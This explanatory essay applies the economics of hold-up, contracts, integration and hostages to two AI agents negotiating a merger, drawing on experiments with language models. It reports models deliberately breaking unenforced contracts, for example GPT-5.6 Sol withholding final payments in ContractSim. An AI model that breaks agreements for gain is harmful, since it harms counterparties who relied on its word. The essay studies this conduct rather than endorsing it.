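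Communication helped for a different reason in Ellingsen and Johannesson's *Is There a Hold-up Problem?* (2004), where both sides claimed a share of the gain at the same time. Without messages, investment was low and the players coordinated poorly. Messages from one side made agreement easier, and when the players coordinated, they mostly settled on fair divisions. Investors did at least as well when the buyer sent the messages as when they sent their own.

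Other experiments give mixed results. In Davis and Leider (2015), people playing retailers and suppliers could exchange repeated offers and comment on the ones they received. In the preliminary results, an option contract again raised investment the most. But people sometimes play as the theory predicts. In the Economics Network's *Case 3*, a simple classroom version of the hold-up game, backward induction (working out each player's best move from the last one back to the first) predicted the students' choices well.

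If AI agents behaved like the people in Cologne-style bargaining games, agent A in the running example might reasonably invest under a contract that B could renegotiate. B's promise to keep the original terms would also have some value, even if nobody could enforce it.

### Language models in the same game

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues gave almost the same game to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*). They replaced euros with thousands of dollars and added a business story. In one scenario, a supplier decides whether to adapt a seawater treatment unit to fittings embedded in an aquarium's tank walls. Each model acted for one company, with instructions to maximise that company's profit.

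The researchers wrote 96 scenarios and had three pairings of models play each one under five arrangements, for a total of 1,440 games. Four of the arrangements came from the human experiment. The fifth had no contract, but the prompt mentioned $15,000 as a commonly quoted, non-binding price, to test whether naming a figure would be enough to change how the models played.

The sellers adapted the unit in all 288 games with a final option and in none of the 864 games with no contract, a reference price or a renegotiable option. With the fixed price, every seller signed and every buyer refused, so no game reached the investment stage. The table compares these results with the human ones. Earnings are in thousands of dollars and come from the scenarios that kept the original numbers.

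| Contract | Pairs of people in which the seller invested | Pairs of models in which the seller invested | Seller model earned | Buyer model earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% | 0 or 1 | 9 or 10 |
| None, with 15 named as a reference price | Not tested | 0% | 0 or 1 | 9 or 10 |
| Fixed price of 15 | 23.4% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Option at 15 | 90.9% | 100% | 7 | 7 |
| Renegotiable option at 15 | 67.2% | 0% | 0 or 1 | 9 or 10 |

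The final option therefore worked better between models than between people, and the renegotiable option had no effect. One Claude Opus 5.5 seller wrote that "whether or not I adapt, the buyer gains more by declining the option". It predicted that the buyer would offer about zero and that it would accept.

No seller invested without protection, so these games could not show how a buyer would have treated one that did. Yao and colleagues therefore questioned buyers separately, telling them that the seller had already adapted the unit. The unit was worth $22,000 in half of the scenarios and $66,000 in the other half, where the researchers had tripled all the values. Every buyer offered $1,000 or less in both. None of them used a renegotiable option. If the sellers had invested and accepted these offers, they would have lost nearly the whole cost of adapting the unit, so they were right not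 to invest.

### Reasoning or recall

The instruction to maximise profit might have produced this ruthless play by itself, so the researchers deleted it and reran the games with no contract and with each kind of option. They also stopped asking sellers in these games to state their expected revenue, in case the question was prompting them to do the calculations. Investment did not change. Sellers still adapted the unit in every game with a final option and in no others.

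That makes it less likely that one sentence in the prompt caused the result, but it doesn't show how a model would play if it cared about the other side. The prompts still described each model as a company's sales or procurement agent, and a model might reasonably assume that the aim of such a job is profit.

The models may also have been reciting an answer they had learned. Hold-up is a standard topic in economics, and Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that language models train on economics textbooks and articles. With the original numbers, a model could have played perfectly by remembering that option contracts protect investment.

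To check, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that the remembered answer would be wrong. In one scenario, adapting the unit costs $8,000 and the unadapted unit is worth $14,000 to the buyer. If the option price is $16,000, the buyer will pay it only for an adapted unit, so the seller should adapt. If the option price is $10,000, the buyer will buy the unit whether or not it is adapted, so the seller earns $10,000 by leaving it alone and only $2,000 by adapting it. A seller that recalled the textbook lesson, or checked only that the price covered the cost, would adapt it anyway.

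No seller made this mistake in the 48 games of this type, and every seller adapted the unit when the option price was high enough to make it worthwhile. The researchers also designed games in which adapting the unit would win the sale but cost more than the option price. Only 9 games reached that decision, all with Claude Opus 5.5 as the seller, and it never adapted the unit. GPT-6.1 Sol never faced the choice because it declined to sign such contracts.

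The models were therefore responding to the payoffs they were given. They may still have learned from textbooks how to solve such games, and Yao and colleagues leave open how the models work out their choices. The source of the skill hardly matters to a counterpart deciding whether to invest, because a model that can apply backward induction to new numbers will find the same opportunities for hold-up as one that invented the method.

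### Who sets the price

In the contract games, the seller invested but never named a price. In a separate test by Yao and colleagues, a model acted as the buyer, made the investment and faced an automated pricing program instead of another model. Sometimes the program named the price and sometimes the model did.

In one case, a film studio was buying a motion-capture service that was worth $80,000 to it, or $167,500 if it first spent $30,000 on equipment that worked only with this supplier. If the studio sets the price, it should spend the $30,000, because it keeps almost all of the extra $87,500. If the program sets the price, it will charge the full value less $500 whatever the studio has spent, so the studio should spend nothing.

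Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the most profitable level of investment in all 768 decisions. They invested when they set the price and did not invest when the program set it, as the theory predicts for an investor that keeps all of the surplus or none of it.

Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, also avoided investing in nearly every case when the program set the price. They did much worse when they set the price themselves. The best choices would have earned $137,000 on average. Haiku earned about $32,000 less than that and Luna about $89,000 less, mostly because Luna offered the program far more than the minimum it would have accepted.

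Much of this seems to come from miscalculation rather than generosity. When the researchers told the models exactly how the program would respond, Haiku's average loss fell to about $5,000 and Luna's to about $37,000. A generous buyer would have had no reason to lower its offers after learning that the program would accept less.

The comparison is weak evidence that more capable models behave more as the theory predicts. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which GPT-4 Turbo, the top model of 2024, scored only 33% better than guessing at economic reasoning in strategic settings. An agent that is bad at such reasoning might invest when it shouldn't, or fail to notice that it could demand more. Advanced agents considering a merger would be less likely to make either error.

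### How strong the contrast with people is

The difference between 67.2% and zero is large, but the two experiments differed. The people were laboratory volunteers playing for their own money, while the models read a business story and acted for a company. The 96 scenarios also vary the story much more than the game. The result doesn't depend on a particular setting, such as an aquarium or a film studio, but the scenarios are not 96 separate tests of how the models treat a partner. GPT-6.1 Sol took part in every game between two models, and Claude Opus 5.5 never played against itself.

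The rules also removed most of what might have led the models to cooperate. Each prompt stated all the payoffs and said that the parties would never meet again. Each model saw the other's moves but could not send it a message, so no buyer could promise a fair price. Ellingsen and Johannesson found that such promises helped between people. Whether they would also help between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol depends partly on whether the models keep their promises.

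### When models break their contracts

Current language models often don't keep their agreements. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation called ContractSim. A customer and a caterer negotiate a contract in ordinary English for weekly deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup, then carry it out over 11 weeks that alternate between payment and delivery. Ingredient prices may change, food may spoil, and nothing forces either side to do what it agreed.

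The models agreed on a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations. All nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that would benefit both sides when prices and supplies were predictable, but only three did in one of the most unpredictable settings. The models rarely added clauses for what should happen if a delivery fell short unless the prompt suggested it.

To study how the models carried out contracts, Sajja and Zimmermann gave them ready-made ones and a programmed partner that kept to the contract as long as the model did. The share of games in which the model broke the contract ranged from 16% for Gemini 3.6 Flash as a caterer to 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer. GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment after receiving all the food, which earned it about 6% more than an honest customer.

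This is the same last-stage weakness that makes relational contracts a poor protection for A: the caterer has no later deliveries to withhold.

The models broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to satisfy as when they were hard, so difficulty does not explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of their written reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of the caterers'. In one example, a Claude Opus 5 caterer delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then stopped because it would forfeit less money than continuing would cost.

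Models can also be victims of hold-up. When the programmed customer refused to pay from the start, GPT-5.6 Sol never delivered anything. Claude Opus 5 kept spending for a while and lost almost $20 on average, in a game where the caterer started with $20 or $40.

Breaches became much rarer, occurring in 3% to 13% of games, when Sajja and Zimmermann prompted the models either not to break the contract first or that the two parties would deal with each other again. The models earned less as a result, and caterers earned much less than a programmed honest caterer would have.

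This suggests that the models' conduct depends heavily on their instructions. In the October games, removing an instruction that encouraged the models to seek profit changed nothing, but the two results are compatible. Here the researchers added a reason to keep a promise, and without such a reason, the models pursued their own earnings.

A could not use this remedy so easily. In ContractSim, the experimenters wrote the models' prompts. Two merging agents couldn't write each other's instructions, and A would need a way to check that B was the kind of agent that keeps its agreements. A also couldn't truthfully tell B that they would meet again, since both agents shut down when the merger is complete.

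ContractSim tests breach rather than renegotiation. The customer keeps the money without asking for a discount, and the rules don't let the parties talk after signing. Hold-up could be subtler, with B breaking no agreement and A formally accepting the new terms. A model that had learned never to break a contract might still treat this as acceptable.

### Contracts that software enforces

Software can carry out some agreements automatically, which removes the temptation to break them. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, using a board game called CT-Bench. The models were older than those in the other two studies: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two versions of Meta's Llama 4 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 3. Each model played against a copy of itself.

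One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. They cross a small board of red and blue squares, spending a chip of the matching colour for each step. Reaching the far corner earns 20 points, and each leftover chip is worth 5. On most boards, at least one player needs help, and a player can promise to spend its own chips on some of its partner's later steps in return for the same favour.

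These promises created a hold-up problem because one player might pay first and its partner might then not pay in return. Without contracts, the models failed to keep an average of 32% of their promises. Haiku 4.5 failed to keep only 1%, while the smaller Qwen model failed to keep 94%. Some of these failures may have been unintentional, since a player could run out of chips.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. An AI judge turned the agreement into a list of the squares each player would pay for, and the software transferred the chips when they were due. A player that lacked the chips to honour the contract scored zero. The two players' combined score rose from 77% of the maximum to 89%.

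Contracts left in ordinary language did worse than coded ones. At every move, the judge reread the whole negotiation and decided whether the agreement covered that move. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 79% of games with the coded contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with the ordinary-language one. Both types of contract covered too few squares, about 1.3 per player when each needed 2. Players with a coded contract made further deals to fill the gap. Those with an ordinary-language contract made fewer, and when they refused an extra deal they usually cited the existing contract. An incomplete contract can therefore leave two agents worse off than no contract if they believe it settles everything.

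On boards where only one player could reach the corner alone, the gains also went mainly to the weaker player. Under the coded contract, the weaker player scored 68% more than with no contract, while the stronger player's score did not rise significantly. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger player may have failed to see how to use its advantage, since the contracts often divided the squares evenly.

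Players bargained harder over points than over squares. In the points version, a player could promise part of its 20-point reward to its partner. On 39% of the unequal boards, the contract awarded points to only one player. Stronger players that made take-it-or-leave-it demands finished 7.4 points ahead on average.

For two merging agents, these results separate whether the terms are enforced from how they divide the gains, much as Dai did. A contract that software can enforce may protect the agent with the weaker outside option, but it may give the stronger agent little reason to sign unless the terms also compensate it for giving up the chance to renegotiate. More capable models might be quicker to demand that compensation than the six that played CT-Bench.

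### From trading games to mergers

None of these experiments involved a merger. The models sold goods, delivered food or crossed a board on behalf of a company or player assigned by a prompt. No model handed over everything it controlled to a new system or shut down afterwards. An agent with lasting goals of its own might care more about how other agents would remember it, or take far greater precautions because it could not undo the transfer.

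The game in the October study is also harsher than a typical merger. The adapted unit is worth nothing to anyone else, and the buyer makes the only offer. Splitting the unit's value equally would be gentler but would not change the seller's decision. The seller would get $11,000 for an adapted unit and net $3,000, compared with $5,000 for a unit it had not adapted. A seller might have a reason to adapt the unit if it had some salvage value, or if the seller could continue to invest during the talks.

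Every seller in the study knew exactly what the unit would be worth to the buyer. In a merger, A and B would have to estimate how much a month of training had improved the joint system, and they might disagree. Under an option contract, B would decide whether to complete the merger based on its own estimate, so A could do good work and still fail to persuade B that the system was worth the price. The uncertainty might also lead A and B to negotiate a worse contract, since the models in ContractSim negotiated noticeably worse ones once the future became uncertain.

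The final option succeeded partly because the experiment's software guaranteed that it was final. The rules stated that if a buyer declined it, no sale could ever take place. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend such options only to parties that can commit not to renegotiate. Because the experimenter supplied that commitment, the study shows what models do once it exists but not how agents could create it, which is their main difficulty.

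Advanced agents might be better at making commitments than people are. Hadfield and Koh discuss the possibility that AI agents could make their choices depend on each other's source code, which would allow commitments that humans can't make. A could then invest only if B's code showed that B would not let the option lapse. The models in these experiments had no access to each other's code, so their failure to cooperate isn't evidence against this idea. Their failure suggests that A would need to see B's code, because A could not rely on B's sense of fairness.

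The agents would also have to choose their contract, which the October games did not let them do. A model could only accept the contract in the prompt or decline it and leave both sides with nothing. The buyers therefore signed the final option, even though it earned them $7,000 and they made $9,000 or more in the games with no contract. A buyer that could choose to play without a contract would have turned it down.

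A lower option price, which the models had no chance to propose, would have benefited both sides. At $11,000, the buyer would still refuse an unadapted unit worth $10,000, so the seller would still have to adapt it. The seller would then earn $3,000 and the buyer $11,000, each more than it made without a contract.

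## Vertical integration as a remedy

Companies that can't write an option as final as the one in the October experiment sometimes buy the other party to the contract instead. A car maker that owns the workshop that makes its metal parts has no separate supplier to bargain with over the tooling.

Economists have two main accounts of why such a purchase helps. Williamson argued that a common owner can settle disputes by giving orders. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore argued that ownership changes what each party could do if negotiations failed. The difference matters for A and B because neither can take orders from a joint owner that doesn't exist yet, but one of them might control the system while it is being built.

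### Settling disputes by authority

Suppose a new car needs different tooling, and the car maker and the workshop disagree about who should pay for it. As separate companies, they might argue over their contract for months, but if they were divisions of one company, their shared boss could order the tooling and decide later which division pays. Williamson describes the firm as its own final court of appeal, under a legal regime of forbearance in which it resolves its internal disputes privately.

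Authority has drawbacks too. Williamson asks why a company could not buy its supplier, leave it alone while things go well, and step in only when that would bring a gain. If this worked, bigger firms would always do at least as well as smaller ones, and a single firm could run everything. But it would depend on promises that are not self-enforcing. The buyer would have to promise to let the supplier's managers keep the profits they earned, to intervene only when there was a net gain, and to share that gain honestly. The managers would have to promise to take good care of equipment they no longer owned. The new owner controls the accounts and can shift profits by changing internal prices or depreciation, while careless maintenance may go unnoticed for a long time.

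*Markets, Contracts, or Firms?* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2025) turns Williamson's argument into a small mathematical model. A supplier's machine can do a regular job, worth 2 to the supplier, or a tailored job for the buyer. The tailored job is worth either 4 or 1, and nobody knows which until the machine is in place. Whoever is in charge picks the job it prefers unless the other side pays it to switch, and haggling over a switch wastes part of the gain, a fifth in one illustration.

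If the supplier is independent, the two sides have to haggle when the tailored job is worth 4. Switching to it gains 2, so they waste 0.4. If the buyer owns the machine and employs the supplier, they have to haggle when the tailored job is worth only 1. Switching back to the regular job gains 1, so they waste 0.2. Integration therefore changes when they haggle but doesn't eliminate it. With these numbers, integration is better if the tailored job has more than a one-in-three chance of being worth 4, provided the machine is too expensive for two competing suppliers to buy one each.

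The model also implies that partial integration may not solve the hold-up problem. If the buyer owns the machine but the supplier remains independent, each can block the other, so they have to bargain regardless of how much the tailored job is worth. Two merging agents would be in this position if one owned the data centre and the other directed the training.

No one has authority over both A and B while they build the joint system. They could build a simple version first and let it rule on their disputes, but either agent could ignore a ruling as long as it kept its own resources.

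### Control when negotiations fail

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argued that explanations like Williamson's are incomplete, because a self-interested owner who sells the workshop and becomes an employee is still just as self-interested. They also assume that the purchase does not in itself let the buyer observe anything new or write a better contract.

The buyer gains residual control, the right to decide how an asset is used wherever the contract is silent. Suppose a publisher has hired a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book, and the book sells unexpectedly well. If the contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one. A printer that owns the press can charge the publisher for agreeing to the second run, a payment the publisher would avoid by owning the press itself.

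*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines this right as simply the power to exclude other people from the asset. In both papers, the parties always reach an efficient agreement after investing, whoever owns the assets. But ownership affects how they divide the gains, and so how much each is willing to invest beforehand.

Under the Nash formula, A receives half of the merged output plus half of the difference between its own outside option and B's. Suppose A's investment adds *J* to the merged output and *s* to what A could produce alone with the assets it controls. A's return on the investment is then

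½(*J* + *s*).

So far *s* has been zero because A's training has been useless outside the merger. A's return has therefore been half of 30, or 15, which is less than the 20 units it puts into training. Now suppose that A controls the unfinished system and, if the talks failed, could use it to get 24 of the 30 units for its own goal. This raises *s* to 24 and A's return to ½(30 + 24) = 27, so A invests.

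After the training, A could produce 64 alone and B could still produce 40. Together they would produce 120, and splitting the remaining 16 equally gives A 72 and B 48. A nets 52, compared with 45 if it had not invested. B also gets more than the 45 it would otherwise have received, so it gains by letting A have control, though 48 is slightly less than the 50 in the original terms. A would at least break even if it could use 10 or more of the 30 units alone.

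A never takes the system away, because the merger goes ahead, but Grossman and Hart point out that this possibility still counts for half of the investor's calculation.

Whether control is enough to make A invest depends on how the agents bargain. Under the outside-option principle, B would only have to raise A's share from an equal split of 60 to 64, the amount A could produce alone. A would then net 44, one unit less than if it had not invested. Control therefore works if A can run the half-built system for its own purposes while the talks continue, but it falls just short if A would have to abandon the merger first.

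Control also does little to encourage the most specific investments. If the unfinished system were useless without B's data, *s* would be zero and A's return would be 15 whoever controlled the system. Hart and Moore show that ownership of the assets makes no difference when every party is indispensable to every asset. Control could therefore encourage A to pay for the system's general training, but it would do almost nothing to encourage either agent to instill and verify the compromise, which neither could use alone.

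### What the other agent loses

Suppose B can also spend 20 on training that adds 30 units to the merged output, 24 of which it could use without A if it controlled the system. With A in control, B's return is only 15, so B does not invest. If the agents give control to B instead, B invests and A stops investing. Either way, they have 100 units left after costs, instead of the 110 they would have if both invested.

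B would be even worse off if A could benefit from B's training without B's help. If A could get 12 units from it this way, A's outside option would improve, and B's return would fall to ½(30 − 12) = 9.

Grossman and Hart conclude that one company should buy another only when the gain in the owner's productivity exceeds the loss in the other manager's. Giving control to whichever party contributes more can be a mistake. Suppose B's training would add 50 units, more than A's investment would, but B's return of 25 without control is enough for it to invest anyway. If A won't invest without control, the agents should give control to A.

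Sometimes a party that invests nothing should own the asset. In an example from Hart and Moore, a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to one rich customer on a yacht. If the yacht's skipper owns it, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the customer. The chef expects only a third of the value, or 80, so doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is easy to replace and drops out of the bargaining. The chef then expects half, or 120, and so learns the cuisine. If the skipper could also spend 100 to add 240, the customer would be a better owner than either the chef or the skipper, because both need the customer's agreement anyway.

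A and B should therefore be careful about leaving the unfinished system with a neutral host. If the host could refuse to release it and demand an equal share, A's return on the 30 units would drop from 15 to 10. The host helps only if A and B can replace it or bind it in advance.

Unlike the yacht's crew, A and B can each keep a copy of the software. If each could use only what it had added itself, both would have a return of 27 and both would invest. But if each could use the other's work as easily as its own, an investment would strengthen both agents' bargaining positions equally, and the two effects would cancel. For example, if A's training let each agent produce 12 more units alone, A's return would be ½(30 + 12 − 12) = 15, the same as if neither had a copy.

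The table compares these arrangements. Each agent can spend 20 to add 30 units and can use the other's additions only in the last row.

| Control of the unfinished system | A's return | B's return | Who invests? | Output after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent can use it alone | 15 | 15 | Neither | 90 |
| A controls it | 27 | 15 | A | 100 |
| B controls it | 15 | 27 | B | 100 |
| Each has a copy and can use only its own additions | 27 | 27 | Both | 110 |
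| Each has a copy and both can use all additions equally | 15 | 15 | Neither | 90 |

Copies therefore help most when the agents' goals or methods differ so much that each contribution suits only the agent that made it. Copies do not protect general abilities, which sole control protects fairly well.

### The remedy is the thing they are negotiating

When a car maker buys a supplier, the contract that caused trouble between them no longer matters. The purchase relies on things outside their dispute, namely money that both the car maker and the supplier's owners could spend on anything, and a court that will recognise the sale.

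Putting A and B under common control would be the merger itself, so saying that integration would protect A's investment only means that A would be safe if they had already merged.

The agents can weaken this circularity by first building the simplest system that both trust, transferring their resources to it, and leaving the training until afterwards. The merged system would then invest the 20 units itself and produce 120. It has only one goal and nobody to bargain with, so it would make every investment that produced more than it used. With 50–50 terms, each agent's goal would get 50 of the 100 units left after the investment, which is what A and B wanted at the start.

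Only the work that has to come before the transfer would then be exposed to hold-up, including designing the system and verifying that it will keep to the compromise. But verification becomes harder, because the agents would have to trust a system that will retrain itself after both of them have shut down. If A's training is needed to make the system reliable enough to receive the resources, A can't postpone it.

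### Control before completion

For work that can't wait, the agents could at least agree at the start on who controls the unfinished system. Hart and Moore assume that the parties can enforce the ownership they agreed on and can't transfer assets secretly. That is reasonable for a yacht, but a rival could copy software without anyone noticing.

Possession might replace some of the missing enforcement. If the system runs on A's machines and B has no copy, A can exclude B without a court. B would still want to inspect the work, and could learn something from each inspection. A's possession would also be hard to reverse if the agents later decided B should have control.

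Alternatively, one agent could buy out the other before construction begins, but paying the seller is difficult. A person who sells a company can spend the money elsewhere, but if B wants staples, hands over everything it owns and shuts down, only A can then make staples for it. A could easily break its promise to do so, just as Williamson's acquiring firm could break its promises. If A rewrote itself so that B could verify the promise, A would become the merged system, so the buyout would amount to a merger. If A made the staples first, B could keep them and ask for more before transferring its resources.

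It would be easier for A to buy only B's claim to the unfinished system, while B keeps the rest of its resources until the transfer. In the example, B gains 3 units from A's control, so A might not have to compensate B.

Companies buy each other under the protection of courts, though they may rarely go to one. In *Economics of Governance*, Williamson cites the legal scholar Marc Galanter's observation that people resolve most disputes through avoidance, self-help and similar means, even when they could sue. But Williamson also notes in his Nobel lecture that the option of going to court as a last resort limits what each side can threaten. A court can also remove a former owner who won't leave the factory. Merging agents, like states forming a federation, might have to provide that protection themselves.

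### Joint ownership with a mutual veto

The agents might prefer what economists call joint ownership, in which neither can use the unfinished system without the other's consent. They could enforce this by encrypting the system and splitting the key between them. Economists disagree about when joint ownership is a good idea.

Hart and Moore found that no more than one party should have a veto over an asset. If both have a veto, each has less to fall back on, so each invests less. The first row of the table shows this case, in which neither agent invests.

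Hart and Moore's result assumes that each investment improves the investor's own skills rather than the asset. They mention an exception that looks much more like an AI merger, where two people build an asset together and intend to sell it. If only one of them owns it, the other has no reason to work on it. Joint ownership may be better because they would have to share the proceeds.

Suppose each agent's training costs 12 units instead of 20 and adds 30 to the merged output, and that whoever controls the system could use 24 of those 30 units without the other agent, no matter who did the training. With a mutual veto, each agent's return is 15, so both invest. With A in control, A's return is 27 but B's is only ½(30 − 24) = 3, so only A invests. Together they have 126 units after costs under the veto and 108 under A's control. At the original cost of 20, though, neither would invest under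 the veto.

A veto can also prevent an agent from using its control to strengthen its bargaining position. *Partnerships based on Joint Ownership* (Blonski and Herbold, 2024) gives an example in which one partner chooses how much to invest and the other decides whether to stay. The best possible choice yields 17 units after costs. The investor chooses a moderate investment if he owns the asset, which gives a total of 16, and the lowest investment if they own it jointly, which gives 14. So far, the example agrees with Hart and Moore.

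Blonski and Herbold add another choice. The investor can spend 3 units on increasing what he could earn with the asset outside the partnership, which adds nothing to what the partners produce together. As sole owner he does this because it raises his payoff from 9 to 10, and the total falls to 11. Under joint ownership the spending would not raise his payoff, so the total stays at 14. Hart and Holmstrom (2002), in *Theory of Firm Scope*, also note that taking assets away from someone can sometimes improve that person's incentives, for example by discouraging such rent-seeking. An AI agent in control of a joint system might be tempted to train it for independent use, at the expense of the work the merger needed.

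Another argument for joint ownership depends on the partners having a long relationship. In Maija Halonen's 2002 model, joint ownership can help patient partners because its results are so poor once cooperation fails that both have a strong reason to keep cooperating. Blonski and Herbold reach a similar conclusion by assuming that partners separate after a breakdown and have to pay to untangle their joint assets. The prospect of that expense keeps them cooperating. Neither argument applies well to A and B at the last stage, when they have no future dealings to lose.

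*A Theory of the Firm based on Partner Displacement* (Hellmann and Thiele, 2012) models partners who may find someone better. Suppose B receives an offer from a third agent after construction has started. If B would gain 5 units by leaving and A would lose 20, B should stay, and A's veto over the joint assets can prevent B from leaving. But if B would gain 20 and A would lose 5, A can use the veto to block a departure that would increase their combined payoff.

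An agent with enough spare wealth could pay the other to leave or stay. Hellmann and Thiele argue that business partners often can't do this, and they cite research showing that owner-managers have on average 82% of their wealth in their businesses. Agents that had put most of their resources into a joint system could also be unable to pay.

In Hellmann and Thiele's model, greater specificity makes joint ownership more attractive, and joint ownership always gives stronger incentives for specific investment. Hart and Moore's general result is the opposite, because they assume the parties always make an efficient deal after investing. That leaves little for joint ownership's veto to prevent, whereas Hellmann and Thiele's parties may separate when they should stay together. A and B would therefore have a better case for a veto if several other agents were looking for partners. If they were the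 only two candidates, the veto would mainly reduce what each could do without the other.

### Fisher Body and General Motors

The best-known example of integration as a cure for hold-up is General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body, which made the bodies for its cars. Klein and colleagues introduced the example in 1978. Car makers were switching from open wooden bodies to closed metal ones, which needed expensive stamping machines. In 1919, General Motors agreed to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, so that Fisher could invest in the machines without fear of losing its customer.

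This protection left General Motors exposed to high prices, because it could no longer go to another supplier. The contract therefore set the price at Fisher's costs, excluding interest on capital, plus 17.6%. It also barred Fisher from charging General Motors more than it charged other car makers for similar bodies, and required arbitration of price disputes.

Demand for closed bodies then grew far faster than either company had expected, and by 1924 more than 65% of General Motors' cars had them. General Motors thought Fisher's price was now too high, and it wanted Fisher to build plants next to its own assembly plants. According to Klein and colleagues, Fisher refused. General Motors began negotiating to buy the rest of Fisher and completed the merger in 1926.

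Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, went further and blamed the contract for the hold-up. Fisher could earn another 17.6 cents on every extra dollar of wages or transport by using more labour than necessary and keeping its plants far from General Motors'. In Klein's view, Fisher's reputation would normally have restrained it, but the surge in demand made the temptation too great. The contract had probably created a greater risk of hold-up than the one it was meant to remove.

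On this account, General Motors escaped future demands but still paid for the earlier ones, because it bought the remaining shares on terms highly favourable to Fisher. If A waited until it was in trouble to try to buy B's stake, B could likewise add the value of its threat to the price.

General Motors could have bought the stamping machines and let Fisher operate them, but Klein explains that this would not have been enough, because much of the specific investment was in people. The Fisher brothers could still threaten to leave after they became employees. But by buying the company, General Motors acquired an organisation in which the knowledge of how to make car bodies was spread across a large workforce, and it would have been very hard for all those people to leave together.

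This reasoning may not carry over to AI agents. A thousand copies of B that shared a goal could probably coordinate a walkout much more easily than a thousand factory workers. If A bought the machines they ran on but still needed their skills, it could remain almost as exposed to hold-up as before.

Coase never accepted the hold-up explanation. Klein reports that Coase considered and rejected it before writing *The Nature of the Firm*. He thought long-term contracts and the need for future business usually kept opportunism in check.

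In 2000, three articles disputed the historical account of General Motors' merger with Fisher Body. Coase found no evidence of a hold-up and pointed out that Fisher had been building plants near General Motors' plants. The sociologist Robert Freeland argued that General Motors wanted to keep the Fisher brothers' services, and that integration made it more vulnerable to their demands. Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber found that the relationship was based on trust, and attributed the merger to better coordination, a secure supply of bodies and the brothers' talents as managers.

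General Motors had also bought 60% of Fisher's shares in 1919, well before the alleged hold-up, but Klein and colleagues say that the Fisher brothers kept complete control. Either majority ownership without control failed to prevent hold-up, as their account implies, or there was no hold-up to prevent, as critics argue. The case is therefore weak evidence that integration cures hold-up, though it clearly illustrates how a contract that protects one party can expose the other.

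### Evidence from other firms

Broader comparisons provide better support for the theory. In 1982, Kirk Monteverde and David Teece studied 133 car components and found that Ford and General Motors were more likely to make a part themselves if it took more engineering effort to develop. This fits the theory because such effort tends to produce know-how that is hard to transfer to another supplier. In 2007, Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade surveyed the evidence across many industries, and Hellmann and Thiele cite their survey as strong empirical support that asset specificity is associated with integration.

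This supports Williamson's prediction about when firms integrate. It bears much less on Grossman, Hart and Moore's property-rights explanation, which depends on how far ownership changes the return on further investment. Ownership may make no difference to that return even when an asset is highly specific, as when A controls a system that is useless without B. Hart and Holmstrom cite three studies from 2002 that support the property-rights approach, compared with the hundreds of tests behind Williamson's.

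Like Joskow's coal study, these comparisons can't rule out other motives or show how much investment the arrangements saved. A company might make a complicated part itself because its engineers are good at it rather than because it fears a supplier's demands.

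## Hostages as a remedy

A hostage is something B values and will forfeit if it reopens the terms, chosen so that B would lose more than it gains by doing so. It protects the other agent by changing B's incentives, whereas ownership protects an agent by improving its own position if the deal fails.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explains why anyone would choose to make themselves vulnerable in this way. No company wants to be sued, but one that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts. Schelling also imagines a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to free his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence but cannot make the promise binding. One solution is to confess to something shameful, or to do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who can then expose him if he talks. B is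 in a similar position, because it would get 50 units if A believed its promise and invested, but only 45 if they merged without A's training.

### Williamson's model

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) distinguishes commitments that support trade from threats that firms use against rivals, and models hostages as an example of such commitments. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) gives a fuller version of the model, in which a producer chooses between two technologies.

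Suppose general-purpose machinery makes a part for $50, and the producer can use all its inputs elsewhere if the buyer cancels. Specialised machinery makes the part for $20, but the producer must first sink $12 into it. The buyer orders now and decides whether to take delivery after learning what the part is worth to it, which is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100. Competition keeps the producer's price at break-even.

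With general machinery, the price is $50. The buyer takes delivery half the time and gains $25 on average when it does, so it expects to gain $12.50.

With specialised machinery and no hostage, the producer loses its $12 whenever the buyer cancels, so it has to recover that money from the orders that go ahead, and breaks even at a price of $40. At that price, the buyer takes delivery 60% of the time and expects to gain $18. But the buyer also cancels when the part is worth $30 to it, even though the producer could make the part for $20.

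Now suppose the buyer agrees to forfeit a $12 hostage to the producer if it cancels. The price falls to $32. If the part turns out to be worth $25, the buyer loses $7 by accepting it and $12 by cancelling, so it accepts. It cancels only when the part is worth less than the $20 it costs to make. The buyer expects to gain $20, as much as a single company that owned both stages would earn. In general, if the hostage equals the sunk cost, the price is the production cost plus the sunk cost, and the buyer cancels only when the part is worth less than the production cost.

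The producer breaks even under all three arrangements, so the buyer is the one with a reason to offer the hostage. Williamson therefore argues that the buyer gives a hostage in exchange for better terms, though it can look like a demand from the stronger side.

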